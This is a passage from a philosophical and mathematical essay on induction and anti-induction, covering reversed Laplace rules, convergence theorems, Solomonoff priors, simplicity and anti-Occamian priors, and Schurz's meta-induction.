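When cards are drawn without replacement from a shuffled pack, a run of black makes red more likely on the next draw. After one black card, the chance that the next is also black is 25/51, slightly less than a half. A roulette player who thinks that red is "due" after a run of black is making a mistake, because the spins are independent.

However, drawing without replacement is not enough to make him right. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered an urn with a finite but unknown number of balls, each black or white, and assumed that every possible proportion of black balls was equally likely. After *m* black balls and no white ones, the chance of another black ball is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2), the same as in Laplace's rule, however many balls the urn held at the start. Zabell explains this match by showing that Broad's urn and Laplace's coin give the same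 probability to every sequence until the urn is empty.

Each red ball drawn has two effects. It leaves fewer red balls in the urn, but it also suggests that the urn held many to begin with. Suppose the learner's prior for the number of red balls among *N* has mean *M* and variance *V*. A little algebra shows that the first effect wins exactly when

*V* < *M*(1 − *M*/*N*).

The right-hand side is the variance if a coin toss decided the colour of each ball. With ten balls and a mean of five, it is 2.5. If the learner knows that there are five of each colour, *V* is 0 and the gambler's expectation is correct. If every number from zero to ten is equally likely, *V* is 10 and the learner should expect more of the same.

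### Coherence without exchangeability

Some sequences have an order worth learning. Consider a learner that applies Laplace's rule separately to the symbols that follow a 0 and those that follow a 1. In the record 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, a 1 has been followed by 0 all three times, so the learner gives another 1 a probability of (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 1/5. The ordinary rule gives 1/2, because it sees only four of each symbol. The first learner is not exchangeable, but it is not perverse either, since it expects a regularity to continue. (Priors that favour sequences with short descriptions, the subject of section 6, also take order into account.)

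Coherence permits much stranger learners. To write down a coherent prior, we can choose any probability we like for the next symbol after each finite record, and multiply these to get the probability of a whole sequence. We can therefore reverse Laplace's rule and set the chance of a 1 to

(number of 0s + 1)/(number of symbols + 2).

After ten 1s, this learner gives another 1 a probability of 1/12, while Laplace's rule gives 11/12. On an endless run of 1s, it predicts 0 every time, with growing confidence. The order of outcomes affects its probabilities, so it gives 1, 1, 0 a probability of 1/8 and 1, 0, 1 a probability of 1/6. But its probabilities obey the rules of probability, so no combination of bets at its odds guarantees it a loss.

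The reversed rule is even correct for some processes. Suppose an urn starts with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1, and at each step someone draws a ball, records its symbol, and returns it with a new ball. Laplace's rule gives the right probabilities if the new ball always has the same symbol as the one drawn, and the reversed rule gives them if it always has the other symbol. A doctor who assigns patients to two treatments could use the second kind of urn to keep the groups about the same size, and anyone predicting her assignments should be anti-inductive.

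### Certainty of success

A theorem proved by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962 seems to imply that evidence will correct such a learner. Suppose that every event to which the learner gives probability zero also has a true probability of zero. Then, with true probability 1, the learner's forecasts for the whole future eventually come as close as we like to the true probabilities.

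Whether that condition holds depends on the prior. If the true sequence is an endless run of 1s, the reversed rule gives the first *n* symbols a probability of 1/(*n* + 1)!, which shrinks to zero. The learner therefore gives probability zero to what actually happens, and the theorem doesn't apply. (Laplace's rule also fails the condition here, because it gives the first *n* symbols a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). Its probability for the next 1 approaches 1 all the same, but its probability for "1s forever" stays at zero.)

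The theorem also applies to two learners who disagree. If they give probability 0 to the same events, each must be certain that their forecasts will converge. Laplace's rule and its reversal do not meet this condition. The reversed rule gives probability 1 to the two symbols being equally frequent in the long run. Laplace's rule gives this outcome probability 0, because one half is only one of infinitely many equally likely frequencies. Each learner is certain that the other is wrong about the long run, and coherence gives no reason to prefer either.

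### Converging on something false

An exchangeable Bayesian learner with finitely many possible outcomes goes permanently wrong only if its prior excludes the truth and everything near it. David Freedman showed in 1963 that this is false when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose every bowl of oatmeal has at least one lump, with no upper limit. In truth, 3/4 of bowls have one lump, and each higher number is a quarter as common as the one before. The learner gives half its prior to a false hypothesis *F*, under which 1/4 of bowls have one lump and each higher number is three quarters as common as the one before. It divides the other half among hypotheses *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on, where *T*ₖ matches the truth except that no bowl has more than *k* lumps. For large *k*, *T*ₖ is very close to the truth, so the prior gives some probability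 to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small.

A single bowl with more than *k* lumps refutes *T*ₖ. After 1,000 bowls, there is a 98% chance that at least one has had five or more lumps, which leaves only *T*₅ and above. No bowl can refute *F*, but it fits worse, typically giving the 1,000 bowls a probability about 10³¹⁸ times smaller than their true probability. Yet if the prior gave *T*₅ and all later hypotheses a combined weight of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, *F* is still far more probable than they are. If the weights continue to shrink fast enough, this holds at every later stage, and the learner becomes practically certain of *F*. From then on, it predicts more than one lump every morning and is wrong about three quarters of the bowls.

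This prior is contrived, and critics could have dismissed Freedman's for the same reason. In 1986 he and Persi Diaconis gave a more natural example, in which a statistician estimates a quantity from measurements whose errors are symmetric but have an unknown distribution. She uses standard priors for both the quantity and the error distribution. For some error distributions, her estimate keeps swinging between two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, as she collects more measurements.

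Lorraine Schwartz had already found a condition in 1965 that prevents such failures. The prior must give some probability to hypotheses that fit the data almost as well as the truth does, measured by the average loss in log-probability per observation. Every *T*ₖ violates this condition because it gives probability zero to something that does happen. The condition is useful for designing priors, but it depends on the truth, so a learner cannot confirm it from its prior alone.

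### Is the certainty arrogant?

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) argues that convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. Suppose a learner divides its prior between fair coin tosses and sequences that eventually repeat some block forever, giving each such sequence some weight. A long enough run of 0s raises its probability of repetition close to 1, and a long enough irregular stretch lowers it close to 0. In the game from section 3, where two players take turns extending a sequence, the player who wants the learner to fail can cause both swings on every turn. Failure is therefore typical in the game's sense, yet the learner gives it probability zero. Belot concludes that Bayesian learners have to be certain of success on problems where they typically fail.

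Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that this sense of "typical" is a poor guide to what anyone should expect. The same player can also push the share of 1s above 99% and then below 1% on every turn, so in a typical sequence the frequencies never settle. A learner whose probabilities followed Belot's standard would hardly be more modest, because it would have to hold extreme opinions about frequencies before seeing any data.

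The reply seems right about the game, but part of Belot's complaint does not depend on the game. A learner is certain that it will succeed because of its prior, and a bad prior makes it just as certain as a good one. A learner using the reversed version of Laplace's rule is certain at the start that 0s and 1s will be equally frequent in the long run, and it remains certain of this after seeing a million 1s in a row.

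## Simplicity priors and whether they can be reversed

The rules of probability let a learner be certain of almost anything, so a Bayesian needs a further reason to choose one prior over another. The most popular proposal is Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The main difficulty, described in Section 2, is that a claim can be short in one language and long in another. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a definition of simplicity that depends on the language less than one might expect, and Solomonoff built a general method of prediction on it.

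### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it as

*K*(*x*) = min { length of *p* : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *U* is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program any other computer can run, and *U*(*p*) is its output when it runs program *p*. We can also think of *U* as a programming language.

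A very short program can produce a million 1s. Müller (2019) points out in *Law without law* that the same is true of the first million binary digits of π, although they look disorderly. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. For example, there are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records of 1,000 tosses can have one.

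The *invariance theorem* limits how much the language matters. For any two universal machines, there is a constant *c* such that any sequence's complexity differs by at most *c* between them. Suppose that a program of 2,000 bits makes machine *U* imitate machine *V*. If we put those 2,000 bits in front of *V*'s shortest program for a sequence, *U* outputs the same sequence. So the shortest program on *U* is at most 2,000 bits longer than the shortest on *V*. The same argument works in the other direction, using a program that makes *V* imitate *U*. A difference of 2,000 bits hardly matters for a sequence whose shortest program has a billion bits, but it can matter more than anything else for a record of twenty emeralds.

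### Programs written by coin tosses

Suppose somebody writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit and runs it on *U*. The *Solomonoff prior* of a sequence *x* is the probability that the output starts with *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*)

The sum includes every program *p* that produces output starting with *x* and would not do so if any bits were removed from the end. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so sequences with short programs get most of the probability.

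Suppose the record so far is ten 0s. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a program that prints 0 forever with one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. In an ordinary programming language, the second program is longer because it needs a counter. If the lengths were 20 and 27 bits and there were no other programs, the probability that the next symbol is 0 would be 2⁻²⁰/(2⁻²⁰ + 2⁻²⁷) = 128/129, or about 0.99.

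(*M* is not quite a probability. Some programs print ten 0s and then run forever without printing anything else, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1. One remedy is to scale them up after each symbol.)

### A limit on the number of mistakes

The Solomonoff prior is also a mixture of the kind described in section 5, and its hypotheses include every process that a computer could simulate. Each hypothesis has some weight *w* above zero, so the mixture gives any record at least *w* times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This property is called *dominance*.

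Dominance leads to a guarantee in four steps:

1. Suppose the true sequence is one that a computer could generate, and its hypothesis has weight *w*. The learner then gives the first *n* symbols a probability of at least *w*, however large *n* is.
2. That probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to each correct symbol in turn.
3. Whenever the learner predicts the wrong symbol, it has given the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, which at least halves the product.
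4. The product never falls below *w*, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/*w*) mistakes.

If *w* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes in total. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly shows that the probabilities the learner assigns to wrong symbols add up to at most ln(1/*w*), or about 69 in this case. It also gives a version of this limit for random processes.

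We can't tell from these limits when the mistakes will happen. Hutter notes that the probability of a wrong symbol at step *t* cannot fall below about 2^(−*K*(*t*)), so the predictions are worst at steps whose numbers have short descriptions. After a long run of 0s, a change at step 1,000,000 is therefore harder to rule out than a change at a nearby step whose number takes longer to describe.

Sterkenburg proves a version of the guarantee that assumes nothing about the true sequence. A forecast's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit. The learner's *regret* against another predictor is the learner's total loss minus that predictor's. The mixture's regret against any predictor it contains is at most log₂(1/*w*) on every sequence, where *w* is that predictor's weight.

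Section 3 described how to defeat a computable predictor by always choosing the symbol to which it assigned the lower probability. The same method defines a sequence on which the Solomonoff predictor loses at least one bit per symbol. By the regret bound, the total loss of any computable predictor on that sequence is also at least one bit per symbol, minus a constant. Always assigning probability 1/2 loses exactly one bit per symbol, so no computable predictor can do much better than that. A learner that used the Solomonoff prior could therefore be wrong every time, but only on a sequence in which no computer could find a useful pattern.

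### Why no computer can make these predictions

Nobody can build the Solomonoff predictor, because it is not computable. It learns every computable sequence, and by Putnam's argument in section 3, no computable predictor can do that. In practice, the obstacle is that some programs run for a very long time before they print the next symbol, others never print it, and no general method can tell them apart.

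A computer can still approximate the prior. It runs all programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one whose output starts with *x*. This estimate only rises toward *M*(*x*). But a prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, and that ratio can rise or fall as they increase.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approach the predictions from below with estimates that only rise. If one could, a computer could use it to build a sequence by adding 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 rose above 1/2, then adding a 0, and repeating these steps forever. The estimate would always pass 1/2 eventually, because the predictor learns every computable sequence. But the predictor would be wrong about every 0, so it would never learn this sequence, which contradicts the fact that it learns every computable one. A computer can at best produce estimates that eventually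 settle on the right prediction, with no way to know how far off the current estimate is.

### Does simplicity do any of the work?

The four-step argument relies on *w* being above zero and makes no use of simplicity. Sterkenburg's first objection is that this is true of the whole theory. Varying the universal machine gives the same collection of priors as varying the weights on all the hypotheses, as long as the weights are computable and none is zero. He concludes that the predictor is reliable because of dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

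A defender could answer that simplicity affects how soon the learner succeeds. When the weight of a hypothesis is 2^(−*K*), the limit on mistakes is *K*, which is lower for simpler patterns. But this only helps if the patterns we meet are simple on the machine we chose, which leads to Sterkenburg's second objection.

The invariance theorem holds for all sequences once two machines are fixed. If we fix the sequence first and choose the machines afterwards, the difference between the sequence's complexities on the two machines "can be literally anything", in Sterkenburg's words. Neth calls a machine "gruesome" if its shortest programs produce patterns that change partway through. If we swap the two program lengths in the earlier example, the probability of another 0 after ten 0s falls from 128/129 to 1/129.

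Muhlstein's *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves that a suitable choice of language can put any finite set of hypotheses in any order of simplicity, and can outweigh any finite amount of data. We cannot solve this by choosing the simplest language, because each language is simplest by its own standard, since it runs its own programs directly but needs a translator to imitate any other language. Müller adds that we can give the next symbol almost any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing the machine, but must then keep that machine for all later predictions. This limits what a gruesome machine can do. Suppose that, after ten 0s, the machine favours a program that prints 1s from the eleventh symbol on. If the eleventh symbol is another 0, that program is refuted, and we cannot switch to a new machine that moves the change to the twelfth.

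The usual reply is that different machines lead to the same predictions in the end. If a computable process generates the data, all Solomonoff predictors converge with probability 1 on its true probabilities. Neth accepts this, and also accepts the reply that we can approximate a Solomonoff predictor on a real computer, for example by limiting how long programs may run. But the two replies can't be combined, because two computable approximations need not converge with each other. Neth argues that we can therefore have a method that stops depending on the choice of machine in the long run, or a method that we can use, but not both.

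Sterkenburg shows that approximating Solomonoff's ideal predictor is a weak requirement. Any computable predictor, including the reversed version of Laplace's rule from section 5, meets it under a suitable choice of universal machine and limit on running time.

This seems to me the weakest point in the theory's defence. Hutter, one of its main advocates, described finding a class of "natural" universal machines as the most important open problem about universal induction, and probably the hardest.

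### The case for Occam's razor

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defend a preference for simplicity against the no-free-lunch theorems. Like the critics in section 3, they object that weighting all labellings equally makes learning impossible, and they propose using the Solomonoff prior instead.

With those weights, Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner has an average error below 1/2 on unseen cases, provided the problem is large enough and only a fixed number of cases remain unseen. The proof relies on a single labelling, in which every case is labelled 1. This labelling keeps a fixed share of the probability however large the problem becomes, so a learner that has seen only 1s gains by predicting more of them. They call the result "extremely weak".

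Their stronger result concerns a learner that chooses the simplest labelling that fits its data. If the true labelling has complexity *K*, there are *n* cases, and the learner sees a small random share θ of them, its error on the rest is at most about

2*K*/(θ*n*).

For a labelling of 500 bits, when the learner has seen 100,000 of a million cases, this gives a limit of 1%. The true limit is somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out some constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits each on a natural machine. This learner is also incomputable, though they suggest that ordinary compression programs could stand in for Kolmogorov complexity.

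This formula refers to simplicity, but it works for much the same reason as in section 4. Few labellings can have short programs, so it is unlikely that any false one among them will fit a large random sample. The same holds for the labellings that have short programs on a gruesome machine. Lattimore and Hutter call their bias universal because it favours no kind of structured problem over any other. That is fair when the problems are very large compared with the translator between two machines. For smaller problems, we also need evidence that actual problems have short descriptions in the languages people use. Section 1 mentioned some evidence of this kind.

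Lattimore and Hutter also show that a learner that prefers simple patterns can be wrong about every new case, even when the truth is simple, if somebody chooses its training cases badly. Suppose the sixteen codes from 0000 to 1111 are each labelled with their first digit, and the learner sees only the first eight in numerical order, which all have the label 0. The simplest labelling that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining codes. If the learner had seen eight codes chosen at random, it would very likely have found the right rule.

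### Must probability fall as complexity rises?

An *anti-Occamian* prior gives complex hypotheses more weight than simple ones. People sometimes argue that such a prior is impossible, though one might expect it to be as legitimate as any other. The argument assumes that there are infinitely many hypotheses, with only finitely many at each level of complexity, and that their probabilities add up to 1.

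1. Take any hypothesis with a probability above zero, say 1/1000.
2. At most 999 others can be as probable, or the total would exceed 1.
3. One of these thousand hypotheses is the most complex, or ties for it.
4. Every hypothesis more complex than that one is less probable than the hypothesis we started with.

Since each level of complexity has finitely many hypotheses, there are always more complex ones, and the same argument works for 1/1,000,000 or any smaller number. So the probabilities must shrink toward zero as complexity rises without limit.

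The argument is valid, but its conclusion is much weaker than Occam's razor because it doesn't limit where the decline begins. Suppose the hypotheses are programs and, up to 1,000 bits, each program is twice as probable as one that is one bit shorter. Each extra bit also doubles the number of possible programs, so each length has four times the total probability of the one before. If we leave only a tiny probability for longer programs, those of exactly 1,000 bits hold about three quarters of the total. This prior favours complexity up to 1,000 bits, and the argument would still allow it if we replaced 1,000 with more bits than all the computers on Earth could store.

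Even a prior that declines from the start can lead a learner to predict the opposite of what it has seen. Each hypothesis in the badly ordered list in section 4 predicts some number of 1s and then 0s forever. We can rank these hypotheses by their number of 1s, starting from none, and give them probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on. After any number of 1s, the hypothesis that the 1s stop now is nine times as probable as all the other remaining hypotheses together, so the learner expects a 0 with probability 0.9. If we also include "1s forever" with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a learner that sees only 1s makes 1,000 wrong predictions before it begins to predict correctly.

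The argument does not apply to a finite set of hypotheses, because such a set has a most complex level, and we can give that level the highest probability. Most real records are finite, so a simplicity prior can be completely reversed in most situations that arise in practice.

### A prior that counts switches

We can work out such a reversal exactly if we measure the complexity of a 0–1 sequence by its number of *switches*, the places where a symbol differs from the one before. We give each sequence of *n* symbols the weight *r*ˢ, where *s* is its number of switches and *r* is a positive number we choose, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

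To find the learner's next prediction, we compare the total weight of the sequences in which the last symbol repeats with the total weight of those in which it switches. The symbols after that contribute the same total in both cases. The only difference is that a switch multiplies the weight by *r*, so

probability of a repeat = 1/(1 + *r*).

With *r* = 1/4, the learner predicts a repeat with probability 0.8. With *r* = 1, all sequences have equal weight and the probability of a repeat is 0.5, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. With *r* = 4, the learner predicts a switch with probability 0.8, so on an endless run of 1s it wrongly expects a 0 every time. Its probabilities are coherent, and they depend on the order of the symbols, so the theorem about exchangeable priors in section 5 doesn't rule them out.

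The table gives the probabilities of the three-symbol sequences that start with 0. Those that start with 1 are their mirror images. The last two columns show the effect of flipping every second label, which here is the middle one.

| Sequence | Switches | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 4 | After flipping | Switches after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 010 | 2 |
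| 001 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 011 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 001 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 000 | 0 |

Flipping turns every repeat into a switch and every switch into a repeat, so a sequence with *s* switches becomes one with *n* − 1 − *s*. In the new labels, the prior with *r* = 4 assigns probability 0.32 to each sequence with no switches and 0.02 to each with two, as the prior with *r* = 1/4 does in the old labels. The reversed prior is therefore a simplicity prior in the new labels, which section 2 used to describe the reverser as a repeater. Someone who saw only the probabilities and did not know what the symbols stood for could not tell which prior was the reversed one.

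Sterkenburg makes a more general point of this kind. Any set of probabilities corresponds to a code that gives probable sequences short descriptions, with a length of about −log₂ of the probability. By the code that fits *r* = 4, the sequence 010 takes 1.6 bits and 000 takes 5.6. So every predictor prefers what is simple by some standard, and to call a learner biased toward simplicity tells us nothing until we say which standard we mean. (Section 8 describes the standards that researchers have used for neural networks.)

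The reversal also works for infinite sequences. Each one has probability zero, so the impossibility argument fails at its first step. The learner assigns probabilities as if certain that each new symbol has an 80% chance of differing from the last. A short program can compute that law, so the Solomonoff prior gives it a respectable weight. A preference for sequences with many switches can therefore be a very simple hypothesis about how the sequences are generated.

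But the two priors still belong to different learners, and, as in section 2, renaming the symbols does not change which of them is right.

The example also doesn't reverse Kolmogorov complexity. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has as many switches as possible, but its shortest program is about as long as the one for 0, 0, 0, 0, …. Flipping every second label takes only a few extra instructions, so it hardly changes the length of any sequence's shortest program.

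Flipping every second label turns sequences with very few switches into sequences with very many, and there are exactly as many of one as of the other. No relabelling could similarly exchange short programs for long ones, because few sequences have short programs and nearly all have long ones. Lattimore and Hutter observe that preferring labellings without structure is therefore barely different from weighting all labellings equally.

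The eight kinds of oatmeal illustrate the difference. Suppose one learner gives half its prior to "all eight kinds are tasty" and divides the rest equally among the other 255 labellings. It expects the first bowl to be tasty with probability 0.75. A second learner has the opposite preference, so it gives "all tasty" no weight and the other 255 labellings equal weight. Its probability for the first bowl is 127/255, or almost one half. After five tasty bowls, its probability for the next has fallen only to 3/7, and after six it is 1/3. Only after seven is it certain that the last kind is not tasty. Relabelling the bowls can move weights from one labelling to another but cannot change their sizes, so it cannot turn the first prior, which gives one labelling a weight of 1/2, into the second, which gives none more than 1/255.

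## Could an anti-inductive learner discover its own failure?

A learner that has wrongly predicted a 0 a million times in a row has plenty of evidence against its own rule. But it has to interpret that evidence, and it may do so with the same faulty rule. Just as an ordinary learner can use induction to argue that induction will work next time because it has worked so far, a counterinductive learner can use counterinduction to argue that counterinduction will work next time because it has failed so far. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) credits the counterinductive argument to Salmon, who published it in 1957.

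### Black's defence and Salmon's objection

Salmon was replying to Max Black, who thought that an inductive argument for induction need not be circular. Black's rule was to infer from "most As examined under a wide variety of conditions have been B" that "the next A will probably be B". If the As are uses of this rule, B means "successful", and most past uses have been successful, the rule implies that its next use will probably succeed. An argument is circular in the ordinary sense if its conclusion is among its premises. Here the only premise is a report about the past, which could have been false. The argument uses the rule but does not include the rule's reliability as a premise.

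Salmon's counterinductive argument passes the same test, because its premises truly report past failures and don't include its conclusion. If Black's defence works for one rule, it works for both, even though the two rules make opposite predictions.

However, the two rules are not quite symmetrical. Suppose the repeater and the reverser from section 1 each apply their own rule to their own record of right and wrong predictions.

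| Sequence | Learner | Its record | What it expects of its next prediction | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | repeater | all right | right | right |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | repeater | all wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | reverser | all wrong | right | wrong |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | reverser | all right | wrong | right |

The repeater can discover that it is failing, but the reverser thinks it is failing only when it is succeeding. This would not have troubled Salmon, because all four records are uniform, and a repeater does well on uniform records. A sceptic can still ask why we should expect such records to stay uniform.

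### Skyrms's levels

The philosopher Brian Skyrms examined sorting arguments into levels as a way to avoid even the appearance of circularity. Level 1 arguments are about the world, level 2 arguments are about how well level 1 arguments work, and so on. Each level supports the one below, so no argument has to support itself. But Skyrms saw that a counterinductivist can do the same. Her level 1 predictions have failed, so she infers at level 2 that they will succeed. That prediction fails too, so she infers at level 3 that her level 2 predictions will succeed, and so on forever.

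The repeater and the reverser show which level matters. Suppose that whenever level 2 expects the level 1 prediction to be wrong, the learner names the other symbol instead. With a repeater on level 2, the learner predicts a repeat after a repeat and a switch after a switch. This is true even with a reverser on level 1, because a reverser that was wrong last time gets overruled. The learner is then right about both sequences in the table. With a reverser on level 2, the learner predicts a switch after a repeat and a repeat after a switch, whichever rule is on level 1, and it is wrong about both sequences. (It is right about 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, so it has its own favourable sequence, as every learner must.)

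The same thing happens with more levels. Swapping the rule on a lower level at most reverses the prediction it passes up, and the level above corrects for that. Only the top level's rule makes a difference. A reverser with a repeater above it will therefore correct itself, but a stack of reversers won't.

### Methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asked what we can conclude when a method's own estimates favour it. We can use an inductive method to estimate the accuracy of various methods, including itself. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where you would need to know which one to read to find out which one to read.

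A method that is not immodest is no good, because anyone who trusted its results would have to switch to a rival. But immodesty is not enough, because an unreliable method can also support its own use. Lewis borrows Stephen Barker's example of a fortune-teller who used her crystal ball to check whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

How much immodesty rules out depends on how we measure accuracy. Lewis considered Carnap's λ-methods, which supplement the real observations with λ imaginary ones, divided equally among the possible kinds. With two kinds and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule. Under a measure that Carnap had used, Lewis proved that for any given sample, exactly one λ-method is immodest. If everything in the sample is of one kind, that method is λ = 0, which after a single 1 gives probability 1 to the next symbol also being 1. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable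 and preferred to change the measure of accuracy.

If we score each forecast by its squared error, immodesty rules out nothing coherent. Suppose a learner gives the next 1 a probability of *p*. It expects a rival forecast of *q* to have an error of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Every coherent learner therefore expects its own forecast to do best. After ten 1s, the reversed version of Laplace's rule from section 5 gives another 1 a probability of 1/12. It expects an error of 0.08 for itself and 0.77 for the ordinary rule. If another 1 arrives, the actual errors are 0.84 and 0.007, but the reversed rule goes on to rank itself first for the twelfth symbol as well.

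### Minds that expect their luck to turn

In 2008, Yudkowsky described possible minds with anti-Occamian and anti-Laplacian priors. These minds think that simpler theories are less likely to be true, and that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using priors that never work, they answer that the priors have never worked before.

Yudkowsky thinks no argument could persuade every possible mind, just as none could persuade a rock. He examines his own standards using those same standards, because he has no others. He expects the future to resemble the past at the simplest and most stable level he can identify, because this has usually worked and because natural selection would have removed brains for which it didn't.

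Yudkowsky accepts that this goes in a loop, but he distinguishes it from ordinary circular reasoning. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connects the paper with helium, so it would be a miracle if the claim about helium were right. Evolution does connect brains with the world they predict. An anti-inductive mind could reply that a method which helped our ancestors is the last one we should trust now. This would not trouble Yudkowsky, because he aims to get things right, not to convince such a mind. His case is better supported by his admission that if the future stopped resembling the past, and he survived, he would have to start questioning his principle. The repeater does the same in the second row of the table, but the reverser has no equivalent response.

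Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that anyone could fully describe such a mind. He offered the reversed Laplace rule as an example, and section 5 showed that it is coherent. But one reader asked the harder question of whether an anti-regular world would be regularly anti-regular or anti-regularly anti-regular. After 0, 1, 0, 1, the reverser predicts 0. If it also applies the reversal to its own record of success, it expects this prediction to be wrong and so expects 1, but no set of probabilities can make both symbols more likely than not.

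So a coherent learner can't reverse every regularity it notices. Yudkowsky's anti-inductive minds also have to trust their memories of past failures and expect their words to keep the same meaning until the end of the sentence. Another reader suggested adding a frog to an ordinary mind and training it to press a button that inverts the mind's conclusion whenever the mind reasons inductively. Such a mind is possible, but it reasons normally until the last step.

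### Reichenbach's vindication

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction without claiming that it will work. His *straight rule* estimates the long-run frequency of an event by the frequency observed so far. If the observed frequency approaches a limit, the rule will eventually come as close to that limit as we like. If it doesn't, there is no limit for any method to find, so we have nothing to lose by using the rule.

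Reichenbach's argument works equally well for every rule whose estimates eventually merge with the observed frequency, including every λ-method with a finite λ. Yet after ten 1s, the straight rule puts the frequency of 1s at 1, Laplace's rule puts it at 0.92, and the method with λ = 2,000 puts it at 0.502. The argument also supports a rule that swaps the two frequencies for the first trillion observations and then follows the straight rule, even though that rule would be anti-inductive for longer than anyone will ever use it. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it was simpler, but then we need a reason to prefer simplicity.

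Schurz instead objects that some other method might predict better than induction. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the straight rule converges to the correct limiting frequency of one half, but a learner that always expects a switch gets every symbol right. A clairvoyant might do as well on any sequence, and we can't rule out clairvoyants by pure reasoning.

### Induction about methods

Schurz's solution is to apply induction to methods instead of events, which he calls *meta-induction*. A meta-inductive learner has access to the predictions and past results of a pool of *m* methods, which may include scientists, fortune-tellers and reversers. In each round, every method predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the learner predicts a weighted average of these numbers. Schurz's preferred version gives a method with a total score of *S* after *n* rounds the weight

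*w* = exp(*ηS*), where *η* = √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1)).

The score for each round is 1 minus the loss, which lies between 0 and 1. The loss must be *convex*, meaning that the loss of an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Schurz then has the following guarantee for every possible sequence:

(average score of the best method so far) − (learner's average score) ≤ 1.77 √(ln *m* / *n*).

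With 1,000 methods and 10,000 rounds, the learner's average score is less than 0.05 below that of the best method, a gap called its regret per round. If a clairvoyant in the pool keeps doing better than the other methods, the learner will eventually follow it.

A learner that copies whichever method has done best so far can be wrong every time, even when each method is right half the time. Suppose one method always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the learner copies the first when they are tied. If the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the learner starts with 0 and is wrong. The second method is now ahead, so the learner predicts 1 and is wrong again. The methods are then tied, and the cycle repeats. A weighted average of the methods' predictions avoids this because a small change in their scores causes only a small change in the average.

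A learner that must answer 0 or 1 can't give a weighted average. For this case, Schurz proposes a group of meta-inductive learners who divide their answers in proportion to the weights, so that the guarantee holds approximately for the group's average score.

### A mixture of two opposite priors

A small example shows why this kind of guarantee needs no assumption about the world. We can mix the two switch-count priors from section 6, starting each with half the weight. One always assigns probability 0.8 to a repeat (*r* = 1/4), and the other always assigns 0.2 (*r* = 4). After every symbol, we multiply each prior's weight by the probability it gave that symbol, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

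Suppose every symbol repeats the one before. After three repeats, the weights are in the ratio 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1, so the anti-inductive prior has 1/65 of the total weight.

| Repeats so far | Weight of *r* = 4 | Mixture's probability of another repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1/17 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1/65 | 0.79 |

If each of the two priors starts with a weight of one half, the mixture's loss on any record is at most one bit more than the better prior's, by the regret bound in section 6. This is because the mixture gives the record at least half the probability that either prior gives it.

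After 1,000 repeats, the first prior has lost 322 bits, the second 2,322 and the mixture 323, not counting the one bit each loses on the first symbol. If every symbol had been a switch, the two priors' losses would be swapped and the mixture would still have lost 323 bits. The anti-inductive prior never changes its own forecasts, but the mixture learns from the repeats by reducing that prior's influence.

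But the guarantee only compares the mixture with its own members. On a record of 500 repeats and 500 switches in any order, both priors lose 1,322 bits, and so does the mixture. A forecaster who always assigns probability one half would lose only 1,000 bits.

### Objections to meta-induction

Wolpert answers Schurz with a version of his argument about cross-validation from section 3. He compares the meta-inductive learner with a rival that uses the same methods but favours those that have predicted badly. For every set of probabilities over sequences that suits the meta-inductive learner, another suits the rival equally well.

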